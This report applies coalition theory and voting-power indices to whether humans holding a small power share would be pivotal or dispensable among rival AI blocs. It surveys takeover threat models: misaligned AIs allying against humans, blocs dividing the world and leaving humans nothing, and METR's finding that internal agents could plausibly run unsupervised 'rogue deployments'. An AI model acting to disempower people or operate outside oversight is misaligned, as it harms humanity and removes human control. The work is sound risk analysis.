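# Would humans be pivotal or dispensable among balanced AI blocs? An analysis from coalition theory

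## The dispute over whether rival AI blocs would need human allies

Coalition theory is the part of game theory and political science that studies players who must join forces to get their way. It covers which groups are strong enough to win, which tend to form, and how members divide the gains. Its usual subjects are parliaments and alliances between states. Some writers on AI have raised a question that suits the same tools: if several rival groups of AI systems held most of the world's power and humans held a little, would any of those groups need humans on its side?

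In the simplest case, two AI blocs, A and B, hold 48 and 47 percent of all power, and humans hold the remaining 5. Winning takes more than half, which neither bloc has alone. A with humans has 53 percent and B with humans has 52, so if each bloc wants to beat the other, humans decide which of them wins.

If three AI blocs split the same 95 percent, with A holding 30, B 32 and C 33, humans still hold 5 percent but no longer affect who wins. Any two blocs win without humans, since even the smallest pair, A and B, has 62 percent. No single bloc wins with human support, since even C would reach only 38 percent.

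### The basic terms

A *player* is anyone who acts as a unit in the contest. An AI bloc, meaning a group of AI systems and the resources it commands, counts as one player, and so does the whole of humanity. Each player's *weight* is its share of total power, out of 100. A *winning coalition* is any set of players whose combined weight reaches the *threshold* needed to prevail, which voting theorists call the quota.

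A player is *pivotal* if it can turn a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. A player that can never do this is a *null player*, whatever its weight. To determine whether humans are pivotal or null, one checks every group of AI blocs they might join to see whether adding them turns a loss into a win.

| Example | Humans join | Weight before | Weight after | Does the result change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
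| Two-bloc | A | 48 | 53 | Yes |
| Two-bloc | B | 47 | 52 | Yes |
| Two-bloc | A and B | 95 | 100 | No, already winning |
| Three-bloc | A | 30 | 35 | No, still losing |
| Three-bloc | B | 32 | 37 | No, still losing |
| Three-bloc | C | 33 | 38 | No, still losing |
| Three-bloc | A and B | 62 | 67 | No, already winning |
| Three-bloc | A and C | 63 | 68 | No, already winning |
| Three-bloc | B and C | 65 | 70 | No, already winning |
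| Three-bloc | A, B and C | 95 | 100 | No, already winning |

Humans are pivotal in the two-bloc example and a null player in the three-bloc example. Even with only two blocs, though, A and B can join each other and leave humans out, as the third row shows. A player is pivotal if at least one coalition needs it to win, so humans can be pivotal without being necessary to every winning coalition.

The last term, *verifiable commitment*, means a promise whose future fulfilment the other side can check or enforce before relying on it. A buyer makes such a commitment by placing money with a neutral third party, but not by promising to pay next year, unless a court would enforce the promise. Suppose A offers humans protection in return for help against B. Once B has lost, A no longer needs the 5 percent, so humans would have to know in advance whether A will keep its word. A also has to worry about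 whether humans will stay on its side until the contest is over.

The two examples were invented for this report, and their weights are not forecasts. Both keep the human share at 5 but divide the rest differently among the AI blocs, so any difference in the human position comes from that division. In both, a coalition needs a combined weight of more than 50 to win, unless stated otherwise.

### Two views of a small human share

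The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein present the hopeful view in a draft. They ask whether the future will contain one dominant superintelligence or several, and they call estimating the likelihood of a single one the "polarity problem". They tentatively judge that several would be safer for humanity. One of their reasons has little to do with human bargaining strength. If one AI in ten shares human values, there is a nine in ten chance that a single ruling AI will not share them, whereas a tenth of a large population of AIs will side with humanity.

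Their other reason, the one at issue here, is that humanity might still have influence inside a coalition even where most of the AIs do not share human values, as smaller states often do in international relations. They give no numbers for this comparison, but whether humanity could tip the result depends on the sizes of the blocs. Its 5 percent is enough in the two-bloc example but not in the three-bloc example. They also concede that humanity could end up as a civilian casualty of long wars between AIs. That is a problem for the hopeful view, because human help is worth most in the same kind of contest, one that neither bloc can win alone.

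In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) writes that an AI system that tries to take power over people by force risks retaliation, and that in a world with several competing systems, humans might ally with some of them against it. The attacker might then do better by trading. Bales presents this as a possibility, and as a reason to doubt that force is the obvious choice.

A third hopeful argument does not require humans to affect which bloc wins. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines superintelligences that care nothing for human welfare but compete for what humans produce. If people can move from one to another, a superintelligence that takes too much drives them away and loses future income, so it takes less. On this reasoning, the humans in the three-bloc example, who cannot change who wins, might still be worth keeping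 as producers, but only if they could leave and made something the blocs wanted. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds that if an AI does not care about humans, competition for human partners can raise the human share only up to the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without them. As AIs learn to do without human work, that fraction goes to zero.

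The opposing view is that the AI blocs would settle matters among themselves. Some who hold it, such as Thane Ruthenis in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, expect AIs with conflicting aims to ally against humans. But AIs could also exclude humans without being hostile to them. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) suggests that evenly matched AIs might escape an endless stalemate by agreeing to share the universe in proportion to their relative power. In the two-bloc example, a proportional deal that covered everyone would leave humans with 5 percent. A deal between A and B alone would give them about 50.5 and 49.5 percent, and humans nothing. Together, A and B are powerful enough to impose the second deal, and both would gain from it. They might still hold back for other reasons, such as a liking for humans or a fear that the other bloc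 would cheat.

Much of the disagreement is about that second consideration. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems are especially likely in conflicts between AIs and humans, which is in tension with the hopeful draft Goldstein co-wrote. Mohseni borrows one reason for such problems from the theory of war: a party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. If A and B can check each other's promises but neither can make a credible promise to humans, the two blocs will find it easier to ally with each other than with humans. But if A is growing faster than B, B has as much reason as humans to doubt what A will do later.

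Bales lists what cooperation among AI systems might depend on: whether they can do the necessary reasoning, whether humans have anything to offer an alliance of AIs, and whether AIs can cooperate better with each other than with humans. The hopeful writers need favourable answers to the last two, at least while the contest lasts. The sceptics' case is easier to make with three near-equal blocs, because humans are then superfluous even if AIs trust one another no more than they trust people. With two blocs, the sceptics' case requires A and B to reach an agreement and keep it.

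### What the question takes for granted

The dispute arises only if there are several AI blocs with their own aims and roughly balanced power. Millidge calls a world with one all-controlling AI "AI monotheism" and a world with many AIs of roughly equivalent power "AI polytheism". Polytheism has two versions. In an "AI-oligopoly", a small number of AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. In a "fully diluted" world, there are so many AIs that economics and evolutionary theory describe them better than direct game theory does. Coalition arithmetic with three or four players applies to the oligopoly.

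With two blocs, the balance must be very even for humans to be pivotal. If three points moved from B to A, the blocs would hold 51 and 44, and A would win alone. Humans would become a null player, and so would B. In general, when two blocs face each other and a bare majority wins, humans can tip the result either way only while the gap between the blocs is smaller than the human share. In the two-bloc example, the gap is 1 and the human share is 5, so the balance can shift only a little before humans lose this power.

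Whether AI development would produce such a balance is also in dispute. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are among the writers most hopeful about a world of several AIs, but they are far from confident that there will be several. In their simple model, the first powerful AI comes to dominate if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than the rival's lag behind it plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 percent. They make a provisional case that attacks will probably be quicker to prepare than defences, and lags longer than attack times. Either would be enough for one AI to dominate in their model.

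Millidge leans the other way. To pull out of reach, a leader must double its capability in much less time than the gap between it and its nearest rival. When Millidge wrote in January 2026, training a successor model commonly took three to six months, which allows few rounds of improvement in a close race. A leader that could beat any one rival might also lose to a coalition of them, and the rivals can anticipate this. Millidge expects the shifting alliances to settle eventually into two camps, very rarely three, of nearly equal strength.

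If that is right, a world that began with ten AIs could drift towards something like the two-bloc example, and a small human share could become decisive again. Humans could not become decisive that way in the three-bloc example with its present weights, because any two blocs together outweigh the third by about two to one. The evidence for the drift is thin and comes mainly from multiplayer strategy games, in which players communicate instantly and mostly care about winning. Millidge acknowledges that the effect has been much weaker in history and calls the essay highly speculative.

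More recent evidence makes the balance look less secure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Faster AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Where a few points separate a pivotal human share from a worthless one, poor measurement may also mean that nobody knows which one humans hold.

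The premise that AI blocs act for themselves is further from present facts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) hold in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody has yet achieved a true society of AI agents. They define one as a large population of agents that make their own decisions and pursue individual objectives under shared rules. They add that agents with little autonomy may instead form a society of their operators. In automated trading, for example, the programs trade on the exchange, but the players are the firms that wrote the strategies.

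*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a sharper test, under which an agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, whether those goals came from training, an owner or the agent itself. An owner who can still revoke the goals remains in charge, even if the agent runs well unattended. By that standard, a "bloc" of today's deployed systems would usually be the company or government that operates them, which humans would already lead.

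There are signs that this is changing. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, it was plausible that these companies' own agents could have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing about it, and that they had a reason to try. In September, METR's president testified to a U.S. Senate subcommittee about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about wider patterns in the risks from agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But a few unsupervised agents are still very far from being a bloc that commands a third or half of the world's power.

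To judge the human position in such a world, one first identifies the players, their weights and the threshold, and calculates who is pivotal. One then considers which coalition is likely to form and what it would offer humans for their support. Finally, one asks whether humans and AI blocs could rely on each other's promises, and whether the winners would keep humans once they had won.

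## Choosing the players, their weights and the threshold for winning

In a contest between AI blocs, the analyst has to choose the players, their weights and the threshold for winning, which a parliament's rules would supply. These choices often determine whether humans are pivotal or dispensable before any calculation starts.

Weights matter only because they determine which coalitions win. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017), a survey of ways to measure influence in voting bodies, describes a council whose three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes. A simple majority decides, so any two members can pass a proposal. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 2 would produce the same winning coalitions. In the two-bloc example, any two of A, B and humans also win, so humans, with a weight of 5, have as much power as the blocs with 48 and 47. An error in a weight, whether of one point or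 several, therefore matters only if it changes which coalitions win.

### Who counts as a player

Humanity could be treated as one player because people share an interest in surviving, and a single negotiator could offer a bloc all 5 points at once. The objection is that people live under rival governments and work for rival companies, and some might gain more from one bloc's victory than from a joint bargain.

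Suppose the human weight of 5 in the two-bloc example is split between two groups, with weights 3 and 2, that join opposite sides. If the larger group joins A and the smaller joins B, A wins by 51 to 49. If they join the other way round, each side has 50 and neither wins. Humanity as a whole has chosen neither result. In the first case, the larger group could still make B win by changing sides, but the smaller group could only add to A's lead. The larger group would be bargaining for itself. If both groups came to depend on their blocs for food or protection and could no longer leave, humans would have no choice left to make.

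An AI bloc could also be treated as one player or several. Copies of one model might share goals and information more fully than the members of any government do, which is a reason to treat them as one. But Bales points out that it is unclear how to count AI systems, since many running copies could be many systems or one. Bales also considers a takeover by specialised systems, each better than humans in a different field, that would have to cooperate to succeed, and a bloc of that kind could break up.

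A break-up could rescue the human position in the three-bloc example. If A, with 30, divides into two halves of 15, then B and one half have 47 together. They lose without humans and win with them, at 52. Humans have gone from null player to pivotal without gaining any strength, so their irrelevance in that example depends on the blocs' internal discipline. (Some humans might also have influence as supporters inside a bloc, which is a separate matter from being a player.)

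### What weight measures

Bales uses "power" for roughly anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or control of computing and energy technology. Working out which coalitions can win requires a narrower meaning, the ability to prevail over rivals. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, build a model in which each state holds a single divisible resource that measures this ability. They compare their model to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. In the real world, several resources could serve as the measure, and a bloc's weight can differ greatly depending on which one is used.

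Compute, the computing power that AI systems run on, is an obvious candidate for setting the blocs' weights because it limits how many systems a bloc can run and how quickly it can develop better ones. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. Compute is also easier to count than most forms of power. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 was in the United States by October 27, 2026, and about 10 percent was in China.

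Those percentages are not the weights of two blocs, because they describe countries, and the American share is spread over competing companies. Ownership is also a poor guide to weight. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but its *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from such companies. A bloc built around a model that runs on rented compute would have little weight of its own if the compute's owner could switch it off. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier systems.

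A bloc's share also depends on the unit. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the October estimates, puts China's share at about 18 percent of chips, which is higher than its share of computing power because China relies more on weaker chips. Shares can also go out of date quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that quarterly additions of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly three fifths of all the capacity ever added is less than a year old, so a bloc that secured most of the new chips could overtake its rivals within a year or so.

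Military force is a more suitable measure of weight if the contest is a war. It is harder to add up, because a force may be strong in one place and useless in another, and its weight belongs to whoever can actually command it. Money is flexible, but only while sellers will accept it and deliver. Export controls already keep Chinese companies from buying some chips they could pay for. Physical inputs such as chip plants and power stations sustain all the other forms of power, but they are the hardest to express as a percentage, because losing a small part of the supply can halt the rest.

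The right measure of a player's weight depends on the contest. In commercial competition, money and compute would matter most, while in a war it would be military force and the resources that sustain it. When the kind of contest is uncertain, working out the human position under several measures is safer than averaging those measures into one weight.

### How large an advantage wins

The threshold stands for the advantage a coalition needs to prevail over everyone outside it, since no formal vote decides the outcome between AI blocs. Setting it at "more than 50" means assuming that the stronger side always wins, however small its lead.

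Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offense-defense balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. If we measure both sides in weight instead, we can convert this ratio into a threshold for winning. A coalition that must outweigh all other players combined by *r* to 1 needs 100 × *r* / (1 + *r*) points out of 100. A stronger defence raises both the ratio and the threshold.

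| Advantage needed | Threshold | Humans in the two-bloc example | Humans in the three-bloc example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | More than 50 | Pivotal | Null player |
| 1.5 to 1 | 60 | Null player | Null player |
| 2 to 1 | 66.7 | Null player | Pivotal |
| 3 to 1 | 75 | Null player | Null player |

In the two-bloc example, a modest defensive advantage makes humans useless as attackers. They can bring A only to 53, so they stop being pivotal once victory requires a ratio of more than about 1.13 to 1. In the three-bloc example, stronger defence helps humans at first. At 2 to 1, no two blocs can win alone, since the strongest pair, B and C, has only 65, but any two can win with humans. At 3 to 1, two blocs and humans fall short, while the three blocs together still win without humans, so humans are no longer pivotal. The next section calculates how the threshold affects how often humans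 are decisive.

Napel notes that under a supermajority rule, a coalition and its opponents can both lose. In a legislature, that leaves the existing law in place. In the two-bloc example with a threshold of 60, the result would be a standoff in which A and B could each hold out without human help. If attack were much easier than defence, the threshold would fall below 50, and A and B could each be strong enough to win alone by striking first, so humans would again add nothing.

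Nobody knows which of these cases advanced AI would bring about. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that defence has historically had the advantage in general military settings, but cautions that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including relative spending and the extent of damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that AI will shift the balance in sometimes unpredictable ways and cites a study suggesting that offence has the advantage in biosecurity. The threshold could also move during the contest. In the simple models of invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment by both sides favours offence at first and defence later.

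There is also no sharp line between enough force and too little. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios*, an analysis of past battles, found that attackers won more than half the time with 1 to 1.49 times the defender's force, and 83 percent of the time with 2.5 to 2.99 times. With roughly 4 to 6 times the defender's force, they won only 65 percent of the time, partly because the data include engagements in which a much larger force made just a limited first attack. An army can concentrate its troops for a single battle, so these ratios do not carry over directly to a whole war.

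An alternative is a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the forces on each side into a chance of winning. In the simplest version, a side's chance equals its share of the total. In the two-bloc example, A's chance is then 53 percent with human help and 48 percent if humans join B. In the three-bloc example, if B and C fight A, their chance is 70 percent with human help and 65 percent if humans join A. The human choice changes the chance of winning by five percentage points in both. Suppose instead that a small lead counts for much more, so that the odds of victory equal the ratio of forces raised to the tenth power. Humans can then move A's chance between 31 and 77 percent in the two-bloc example, but they change the chance of B and C by only about 0.2 points in the three-bloc example. The contrast between the two examples therefore depends on small leads being close to decisive.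 If chance plays a large part, a 5 percent share has a small effect in almost every case.

### When weights do not add up

All of this assumes that allies' weights add up, but allies may get in each other's way. Humans have little margin for this in the two-bloc example. A and humans have 53 points, so losing 3 through poor coordination would end their majority. B and humans would lose theirs with an even smaller loss. A and B together could lose 44 points and still win. In the three-bloc example, poor coordination could help humans. If an alliance of A and B lost 12 of its 62 points, it would need humans to win.

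Allies may also be worth more together than apart, as when one has chip plants and the other has electricity. Napel gives a six-player game that no set of weights can describe. In effect, the players form three pairs, A and B, C and D, and E and F, and a coalition wins if it contains at least one complete pair and loses otherwise. So {A, B} and {C, D, E, F} win, while {A, C, E} and {B, D, F} lose. The two winning coalitions together contain each player once, as do the two losing ones, so their total weights must be equal. But the two winning coalitions must together weigh at least twice the threshold, and the two losing ones must weigh less than that. When resources complement each other in this way, one has to list the winning coalitions directly.

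### Vetoes from inputs that nobody can replace

The most important exception for humans arises when every bloc needs an input that only humans can supply. No coalition could then win without humans, however little weight they have. In the three-bloc example, even A, B and C together would lose, despite their 95 points.

Some vetoes can still be written as weights, provided the weights no longer stand for resources. Napel does this for the UN Security Council, leaving abstentions aside. The five permanent members get a weight of 7 each, the ten others get 1 each, and the threshold is 39. If one permanent member refuses, the other fourteen members reach only 38. In the three-bloc example with a human veto, each bloc could get 1 and humans 3, with a threshold of 5. Humans then hold half the total weight, although they still have only 5 percent of the resources.

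In the chip trade, a supplier with a small overall share can still control a chokepoint. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, but holds about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Further along the supply chain, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, supplies the advanced logic wafers and chip packaging tracked in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

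Humans would have a veto only if they could withhold the input. If a bloc could seize a power station intact, the station would add to the bloc's weight. The input also has to be irreplaceable for as long as the contest lasts. A bloc that has a year's supply stored and expects to win in six months does not need to bargain for more.

The veto ends when a substitute is good enough and plentiful enough for a coalition to win without humans. One bloc may have such a substitute before the others. In the three-bloc example, if only A has one and shares it with its allies, A can win with either B or C, but B and C together still need humans. Once every bloc has a substitute, the original weights apply again.

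Building a substitute can take a long time. Epoch AI estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and could produce around 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Replacing one scarce input may therefore require another. Human labour may be easier to replace, at least for advanced AI. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are capable enough to gain power over humans but still benefit from their work, and doubts whether such a zone must exist. Humans could hold a veto based on their labour only while AI systems still benefited from it.

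### Signs of a badly specified game

A verdict is suspect if it flips when a weight moves by a single point, as it would if A went from 50 to 51, because nobody can measure power that precisely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The same proportional error would put a weight of 48 anywhere from about 34 to 60.

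Such a flip can also reflect a contest that really is close. In that case, the range of weights over which humans are pivotal is more useful than a single verdict. But if the answer changes when the analyst counts chips instead of computing power, or owners instead of users, the analyst has not yet settled what weight means. Something is also wrong if humans come out as a null player in a world where the blocs' data centres would stop running without them. And if nobody can say what the winners could do that they could not do before, there is no basis for choosing a threshold.

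## Calculating how often humans would be decisive

Checking whether humans are pivotal gives a yes-or-no answer. A *power index* measures how often a player is pivotal, as a number from 0 to 1. The Shapley–Shubik and Penrose–Banzhaf indices are the two in common use. Both give a score of 0 to null players and no one else, but they can give the other players different scores.

### The two indices

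Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced their index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). Suppose players join a coalition one at a time until everyone is in. The player whose arrival brings the combined weight up to the threshold is pivotal in that order. A player's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) suggests that players would want this position because whoever completes a winning coalition can control the form or division of the winnings.

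With *n* players there are *n*! orders, meaning *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Three players have 6 orders, but six players have 720, so it is quicker to work with sets of players. Suppose humans turn a losing set of *s* other players into a winning one. Those *s* players can arrive before humans in *s*! orders, and the remaining *n* − *s* − 1 can arrive afterwards in (*n* − *s* − 1)! orders. This gives the formula:

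A player's Shapley–Shubik index is the sum of *s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*! over every losing set that the player turns into a winning one by joining, where *n* is the total number of players and *s* is the number in the losing set.

The Penrose–Banzhaf index ignores the order of joining and gives every set the same importance:

Penrose–Banzhaf index = the number of losing sets that the player turns into winning ones, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

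The divisor is the number of sets that the other *n* − 1 players can form, with each player either in or out. The statistician Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, and the American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965.

Both indices can also be read as the probability that a player is pivotal. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, describe two models by the mathematician Philip Straffin. If every player decides independently, with an even chance of joining, this probability is the Penrose–Banzhaf index. If all players have the same probability *p* of joining, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it is the Shapley–Shubik index. A high *p* represents a proposal that appeals to everybody. Petróczy and Csató prefer the second model for the EU Council, because one country's support for a bill makes support from others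 more likely.

### The two-bloc example, order by order

With A at 48, B at 47 and humans (H) at 5, there are six orders.

| Order of joining | Combined weight after each arrival | Pivotal player |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, H | 48, 95, 100 | B |
| A, H, B | 48, 53, 100 | H |
| B, A, H | 47, 95, 100 | A |
| B, H, A | 47, 52, 100 | H |
| H, A, B | 5, 53, 100 | A |
| H, B, A | 5, 52, 100 | B |

No player wins alone and any two win together, so the second to join is always pivotal. Each player is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3.

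The Penrose–Banzhaf index counts how often humans turn a losing set into a winning one. Without humans, the possible sets are nobody, A alone, B alone, and both. Humans turn A alone and B alone into winners, so their index is 2/4, or 1/2. A and B also have 1/2 each. Straffin's models give the same results. If A and B each join independently with probability *p*, humans are pivotal when exactly one of them has joined, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 1/2 when *p* is 1/2, and averages 1/3 over all values of *p* from 0 to 1.

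Humans have about a tenth of A's weight but the same index. Shapley and Shubik noticed a similar effect in companies with two equally large owners, where small shareholders have more power per share than the large ones. This suggested to them that such a situation is "highly unstable". In the two-bloc example, A has a strong reason to seek the 3 extra points that would let it win alone.

### How the threshold changes the human index

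In the three-bloc example, with A at 30, B at 32 and C at 33, the human index depends on the *minimal winning coalitions*, which are winning coalitions that would lose if any one member left. A player that belongs to none of them is a null player.

| Threshold | Minimal winning coalitions | Human Shapley–Shubik index | Human Penrose–Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | AB, AC, BC | 0 | 0 |
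| Two thirds (66.7) | ABC, ABH, ACH, BCH | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Three quarters (75) | ABC | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimity (100) | ABCH | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Humans are never decisive under a simple majority, where any two blocs can win without them, or at three quarters, where a coalition wins only if it includes all three blocs, with or without humans. At two thirds, any three of the four players can win, so all four have equal power, even though humans hold only 5 points. Under unanimity, all four are equal again because each can prevent a victory. In a contest without formal votes, that would mean even the weakest player could ruin the result for everyone else.

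At a threshold of two thirds, the human index is 1/4, but only by a narrow margin, because A, B and humans together have just 67. At 68 that coalition fails, and the index falls to 1/6. At 70 the only winning coalition of humans and two blocs is B, C and humans, and the index is 1/12. Above 70 the index is 0 until the threshold passes 95. According to *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016), tiny changes in the threshold can cause sharp swings of this kind. Petróczy and Csató give a smaller example with weights of 4, 2 and 1. As the threshold rises from 3 to 7 in steps of 1, the smallest player's index goes from 1/6 to 0, back to 1/6, back to 0, and then to 1/3.

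Near-equal blocs can also differ sharply in power. In the three-bloc example with a threshold of 64, B and C can win as a pair, with 65, but A needs either the other two blocs or one of them plus the humans. A's index is therefore 1/6, the same as the humans', while B and C have 1/3 each, even though A has only 2 points less than B. Oren, Filmus and colleagues (2014) studied the same effect in *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting*, using parties that have nearly equal weights because their seats come from random votes. When the threshold is close to a small multiple of the average weight, the weakest party's expected index is about half of an equal share. When the threshold is well away from such multiples, all the parties are very likely to have equal power.

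A player's Shapley–Shubik index is highest when the threshold is set so that no coalition can win without that player. *The Distribution of A Priori Voting Power in the EC Council* (Herne and Nurmi, 1993) gives the example of a party with 25 of 100 seats, whose index peaks at a threshold of 76. For humans with 5 points, the corresponding threshold is 96. Their index is then 1/3 in the two-bloc example and 1/4 in the three-bloc example, and no other threshold gives them a higher one.

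Nobody knows what the threshold would be in a contest between AI blocs, so it helps to average human power over the possible thresholds. In any order of joining, humans raise the combined weight by 5 points when they join, so they are pivotal for a 5-point range of thresholds out of 100. Their Shapley–Shubik index, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100, is therefore exactly 5 percent, however the blocs divide the other 95 points. The average is the same over thresholds from 50 to 100. But this power is concentrated in a few short ranges. Between 50 and 100, humans in the three-bloc example have power only at thresholds from 62 to 70 and above 95, which together cover 13 of the 50 points.

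### Even and odd numbers of equal blocs

Suppose *n* AI blocs are exactly equal and a simple majority wins. A small human share has power if *n* is even and none if *n* is odd.

An even number of blocs can split into two halves of equal weight. Humans hold the remaining weight, so neither half has a majority and humans can make either one win. If the human share is below 2/(*n* + 2), a coalition with one more bloc than half wins without humans, and a coalition with one fewer loses even with them. Humans are therefore pivotal only when exactly half the blocs have joined before them. This happens in one of the *n* + 1 equally likely places they can occupy in the order, so their index is 1/(*n* + 1). Each bloc has the same index.

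An odd number of blocs cannot split evenly, so one side must have at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them. If the human share is below 1/(*n* + 1), that many blocs win without humans, and the remaining (*n* − 1)/2 lose even with human help. Once the human share exceeds 1/(*n* + 1), (*n* + 1)/2 blocs no longer have a majority, and (*n* − 1)/2 blocs can win with humans. Humans are then pivotal in two places in the order, so their index jumps from 0 to 2/(*n* + 1).

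| Equal AI blocs | Index of a small human share | Human share at which the index jumps | Index just above that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 33.3% | 3/5 |
| 5 | 0 | 16.7% | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1/7 | 25% | 3/7 |
| 7 | 0 | 12.5% | 1/4 |

With three blocs, the human index jumps from 0 to 1/2 as the human share passes 25 percent, the largest of the jumps that start from zero. If humans hold 24 percent, each bloc has about 25.3 percent, so any two blocs have about 50.7 percent and win without humans. If humans hold 26 percent, each bloc has about 24.7 percent, so two blocs fall just short of a majority, while humans and any one bloc have about 50.7 percent and win. At exactly 25 percent, all four players are equal, any three of them win, and each has an index of 1/4.

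A 5 percent share would never make humans decisive against an odd number of equal AI blocs from 3 to 17. With 19 blocs, humans would have the same share as each bloc, and with 21, they would have a power index of 1/11.

Napel uses the same alternation to show that power need not become proportional to weight as a voting body grows. One player has a weight of 1, all the others have 2, and a simple majority decides. Each time another large player joins, the small player either gains power or loses all of it, however large the body becomes. Napel calls the example contrived. It is also contrived as a model of AI blocs, because the blocs would have to be equal or very nearly so. Growth, theft of resources or the loss of a single data centre could upset that equality.

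### A test for blocs of any size

Humans are pivotal if and only if some set of AI blocs loses alone but wins with humans. Such a set must fall short of the winning threshold by no more than the human weight. With whole-number weights totaling 100, a simple majority is at least 51 points, so humans with 5 points are pivotal only if some set of blocs has a combined weight of 46 to 50. In the three-bloc example, the possible totals are 30, 32, 33, 62, 63, 65 and 95, so humans are never pivotal.

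With more blocs, their combined totals can easily fall outside the range in which humans are decisive. Suppose five blocs hold 25, 22, 19, 16 and 13 points, and humans hold 5. The two largest blocs have 47 together and the three smallest have 48, so humans can make either side win. Every other set of blocs either wins without humans or loses even with them. The two-bloc set adds 2! × 3! / 6! = 1/60 to the human Shapley–Shubik index, and the three-bloc set adds 3! × 2! / 6! = 1/60. The index is therefore 1/30, or 24 of the 720 orders. The Penrose–Banzhaf index is 2/32, or 1/16.

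If those five blocs had held 19 points each, humans would have had no power. Their unequal sizes gave humans a little. Unequal sizes can also give humans power when there are three blocs. If A has 48 points, B has 27 and C has 20, then A can win with any one ally, while B and C together need humans to beat A. Humans and B each have an index of 1/6, although B has more than five times the weight of humans.

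An even number of unequal blocs does not guarantee that humans matter, either. With blocs of 30, 28, 25 and 12, any two of the three largest have a majority, so neither the 12-point bloc nor humans can change any result. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) describes a similar case with four districts that have 12, 9, 6 and 2 electoral votes. The first three are equally powerful, and the fourth can never determine the winner.

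Each additional bloc doubles the number of sets to check. With ten unequal blocs there are 1,024 sets, and at least one is likely to fall within 5 points of victory. But being pivotal in one set would not make humans important. Napel reports theorems showing that, under certain conditions, the ratio between any two players' power approaches the ratio between their weights as the number of players grows. One condition is that no player keeps a large share. In Millidge's "fully diluted" world of very many AIs, the human index would then be close to 5 percent. Humans could have a much higher index with so small a share only if there were a few large blocs in the right proportions.

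### What the indices leave out

Critics object that power indices ignore what the players want. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis raised this complaint against using the indices to study the European Union, and Felsenthal and Machover (2003) discuss it in *A Priori Voting Power*. The objection is clearly strong in the two-bloc example. If A and B will never join each other, every winning coalition that can form includes humans. If A and B would rather deal with each other than with humans, they will form a winning coalition without humans. The human index is 1/3 in both cases. Herne and Nurmi add that the indices overlook control of the agenda. For example, a bloc that decides who may negotiate with whom could keep humans out of talks in which their 5 points would have mattered.

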